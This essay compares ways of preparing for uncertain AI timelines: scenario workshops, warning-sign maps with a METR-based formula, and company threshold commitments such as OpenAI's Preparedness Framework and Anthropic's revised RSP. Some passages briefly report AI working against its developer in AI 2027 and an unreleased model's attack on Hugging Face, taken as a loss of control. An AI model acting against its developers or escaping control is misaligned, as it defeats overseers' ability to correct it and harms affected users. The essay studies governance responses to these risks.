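Brundage (2019), in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a workshop he ran in Oxford in June 2017 for 11 people, most of them experts. They started with a long list of factors that could affect the future of AI and chose two that were uncertain, important and open to human influence: whether countries and companies would cooperate or compete, and whether governments would treat AI as a security matter. Combining these gave four possible futures. Small groups then filled in the details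 of each, such as who would hold power and what could go wrong.

One of the workshop's four futures combined tight security with international arms control, although many observers expect an arms race if governments treat AI as a security matter. Brundage then checked two influential analyses of AI policy, including a 2016 White House report, and found that neither mentioned terrorism. Any plan based on them would not have been tested against terrorism, one of the main reasons governments might take control of AI.

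There is less evidence that the workshop changed anyone's judgement. Brundage had expected participants to become less confident in their predictions, but their average confidence fell only from 58.75 to 58.59 on a scale of 0 to 100. Eleven people are too few to show a small effect. Choosing the two uncertainties also took so long that the groups never turned their notes into full stories. Some participants did say afterwards that they were considering a wider range of futures.

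Planners can write scenarios with different arrival dates for transformative AI. Ord gives the example of American limits on chip sales to China. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the limits may help to keep China behind. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, and the limits may have helped it to get ahead. Ord says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the limits but concentrated on shorter timelines. Scenarios for both dates would make the danger harder to overlook, though they would not show which date is right.

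*AI 2027* goes into far more detail than the Oxford groups did. Its two endings depend on whether the leading American company slows down after finding signs that its AI is working against it. Readers can therefore ask who would make that decision and what they would know. The detail also led many readers to treat the story as a forecast, although events have moved somewhat more slowly than its plot. Ord expects some people to dismiss the wider warnings about AI if 2027 passes without the events in the story.

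Scenario planning assumes that planners will use each story to test their decisions. Its main failure is that a vivid story can make one future seem more likely than it is. Planners can reduce this risk by writing several stories with different dates and asking which stories would make each decision a mistake. The RAND report compares this to military planning for a war over Taiwan, which officers prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

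### Watching for early warning signs

Planners can also wait for particular signs before they start the most expensive preparations. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, describes a way to choose those signs. Experts first identify the advances that would have to come before a major change, such as high-level machine intelligence. They then draw a map with an arrow from each advance to any others it would make possible. The best warning signs are the advances with the most outgoing arrows, because reaching one of them could lead to rapid progress in several directions.

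One of Cremer and Whittlestone's examples is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. Their map links it to other abilities, including continual learning. They wanted signs like this to give the public, as well as officials, time to influence how people use AI.

The method assumes that experts know which abilities depend on which, and that AI will develop along the paths they have drawn. GPT-6 Astra, which learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 from its own notes, shows how these assumptions can fail. Some experts would call such notes flexible memory, while others would call them a substitute for it. People who had agreed to act when AI acquired flexible memory could therefore still be arguing about whether it had.

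A sign also has to appear early enough. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, and the danger begins at a working year of 2,000 hours, the warning level for a preparation that takes T months is:

warning level = 2,000 hours / 2^(T/4)

An 18-month preparation would have to start when the horizon reached about 88 hours. Second-hand reports of METR's November results put the horizon at around 40 hours, so it would reach that level in spring 2027. A five-year preparation would have to start when the horizon was less than four minutes. GPT-4 reached about that level in March 2023, when few governments would have accepted AI's ability to do four-minute tasks as a reason to build new institutions.

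Earlier signs also tend to be less reliable. On the example timeline, AGI has a 39% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. Suppose a sign would appear in 80% of the cases where AGI arrives by then and in 40% of the others. Seeing the sign would raise the chance only to 56%. If the sign would appear in just 10% of the other cases, seeing it would raise the chance to 84%, but a sign that specific may not appear until very late.

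The RAND report suggests tracking several signs together and gives two examples that should make planners reconsider a late timeline: AI that can complete weeks-long software projects without help, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both may be close. At the pace of March to August 2026, the share of research that Anthropic says Claude "leads" would pass half early in 2027, though "leading" research may not be quite the same as automating it.

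Lists of warning signs go out of date quickly. In early 2026, the RAND report described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath. By September, the top score was 94%. The report also warns against using signs as trip wires for a fixed response, because people cannot define the right level in advance and will dispute what it means when AI reaches it. But without an agreed response, people may notice a warning sign and do nothing, which is the main way this method fails.

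### Promising to act at a threshold

AI companies have tried to solve that problem by writing down their response in advance. A company names a danger, defines the level of ability that would create it, and lists the safeguards that a model at that level must have. It tests its models and promises to stop work on any model that reaches the level before the safeguards are ready. This works only if the tests detect the ability and the company keeps its promise when stopping is expensive.

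OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI applied the stricter rule in August 2026, while it was still unsure whether Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. More than three weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. This was an important success for the method, because a rule that required proof would have left the model under weaker controls during those weeks.

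OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives three reasons for urgency: the attack on Hugging Face, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's internal research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse and stop long tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

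The framework did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a different unreleased model was responsible, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level. Even a company that watches a threshold carefully can lose control of a system it has not judged to have crossed it. Axios also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The new version may be better, but a company has not fully committed to its rules if it can change them when they become hard to follow.

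Anthropic had made a similar promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training temporarily if its AI advanced faster than it could put the necessary safety procedures in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out levels of ability and the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable at each one.

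Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to the company's account, summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the old policy had led Anthropic to strengthen its own safeguards and had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks. California and New York had then put the idea of such frameworks into law. But the company also said that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had acted slowly.

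An unofficial summary of the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that one company may be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. It cites a RAND study's finding that companies could not yet protect their models from the most capable state hackers without help from national security agencies. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also replaces firm commitments with published safety goals, and Anthropic will report how well it meets them.

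These reasons have some merit, because a company that stops alone may lose its lead and barely delay the best AI in the world. But Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors and that government would move slowly, and other people can't plan much around a promise that holds only while it is easy to keep.

People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and the text said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The insider accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression. A LessWrong commenter on the post says that Anthropic employees described the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. Mowshowitz objects that the company now relies on arguments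 it finds reasonable.

Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training in August, six months after it dropped the pledge, so a company can stop without having promised to. But governments and rivals cannot count on a pause that depends on the company's judgement at the time. The main flaw of threshold commitments is that the company that makes the promise also runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rules. Laws or agreements between companies could remove some of that freedom, but only if outsiders can see the test results.

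### The five methods at three dates

The table assumes work starts at the end of 2026, a simple law takes 18 months and a new institution takes five years. It covers three cases, in which AGI arrives at the end of 2028, at the end of 2034 or after 2045. The entries are judgements based on each method's strengths and failures.

| Method | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2034 | Arrival after 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
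| Divide effort between dates | **Ready:** emergency plans and short research projects. **Wasted:** most long projects. **Missing:** new institutions and newly trained experts. | **Ready:** five-year projects and a larger workforce. **Wasted:** some emergency work. **Missing:** projects that need ten years or more. | **Ready:** new research fields and mature institutions. **Wasted:** work tied to the AI and politics of 2026. **Missing:** little, if donors stay interested. |
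| Choose measures that help under every date | **Ready:** incident reports and whistleblower protection. **Wasted:** very little. **Missing:** enough trained inspectors, and rules for the most dangerous systems. | **Ready:** testing centres and expert officials. **Wasted:** very little. **Missing:** rules for the most dangerous systems, unless governments add them. | **Ready:** the same, if governments keep paying. **Wasted:** some upkeep. **Missing:** skills that fade during quiet years. |
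| Plan with scenarios | **Ready:** a rehearsed response, if one story had an early date. **Wasted:** stories about later dates. **Missing:** time to fix the gaps that planners found. | **Ready:** plans that planners have tested and revised. **Wasted:** details about today's companies and leaders. **Missing:** plans for events nobody imagined. | **Ready:** experience of revising plans. **Wasted:** almost every story from 2026. **Missing:** current stories, unless planners keep writing them. |
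| Watch for warning signs | **Ready:** measurements of AI progress. **Wasted:** signs meant to give years of notice. **Missing:** time to act on them. | **Ready:** preparations that began when the signs appeared. **Wasted:** responses to false alarms. **Missing:** defences against abilities that experts left off their maps. | **Ready:** a long record of which signs were reliable. **Wasted:** signs tied to old designs. **Missing:** public trust, if there were many false alarms. |
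| Promise to act at a threshold | **Ready:** safeguards for dangers that companies have already defined. **Wasted:** delays to models that were safe. **Missing:** limits that also bind rivals. | **Ready:** safeguards that companies have improved through use, and perhaps laws that require them. **Wasted:** thresholds that companies have rewritten. **Missing:** safeguards against dangers with no threshold. | **Ready:** binding rules, if governments adopted them. **Wasted:** tests designed for the models of 2026. **Missing:** any promise that companies dropped along the way. |
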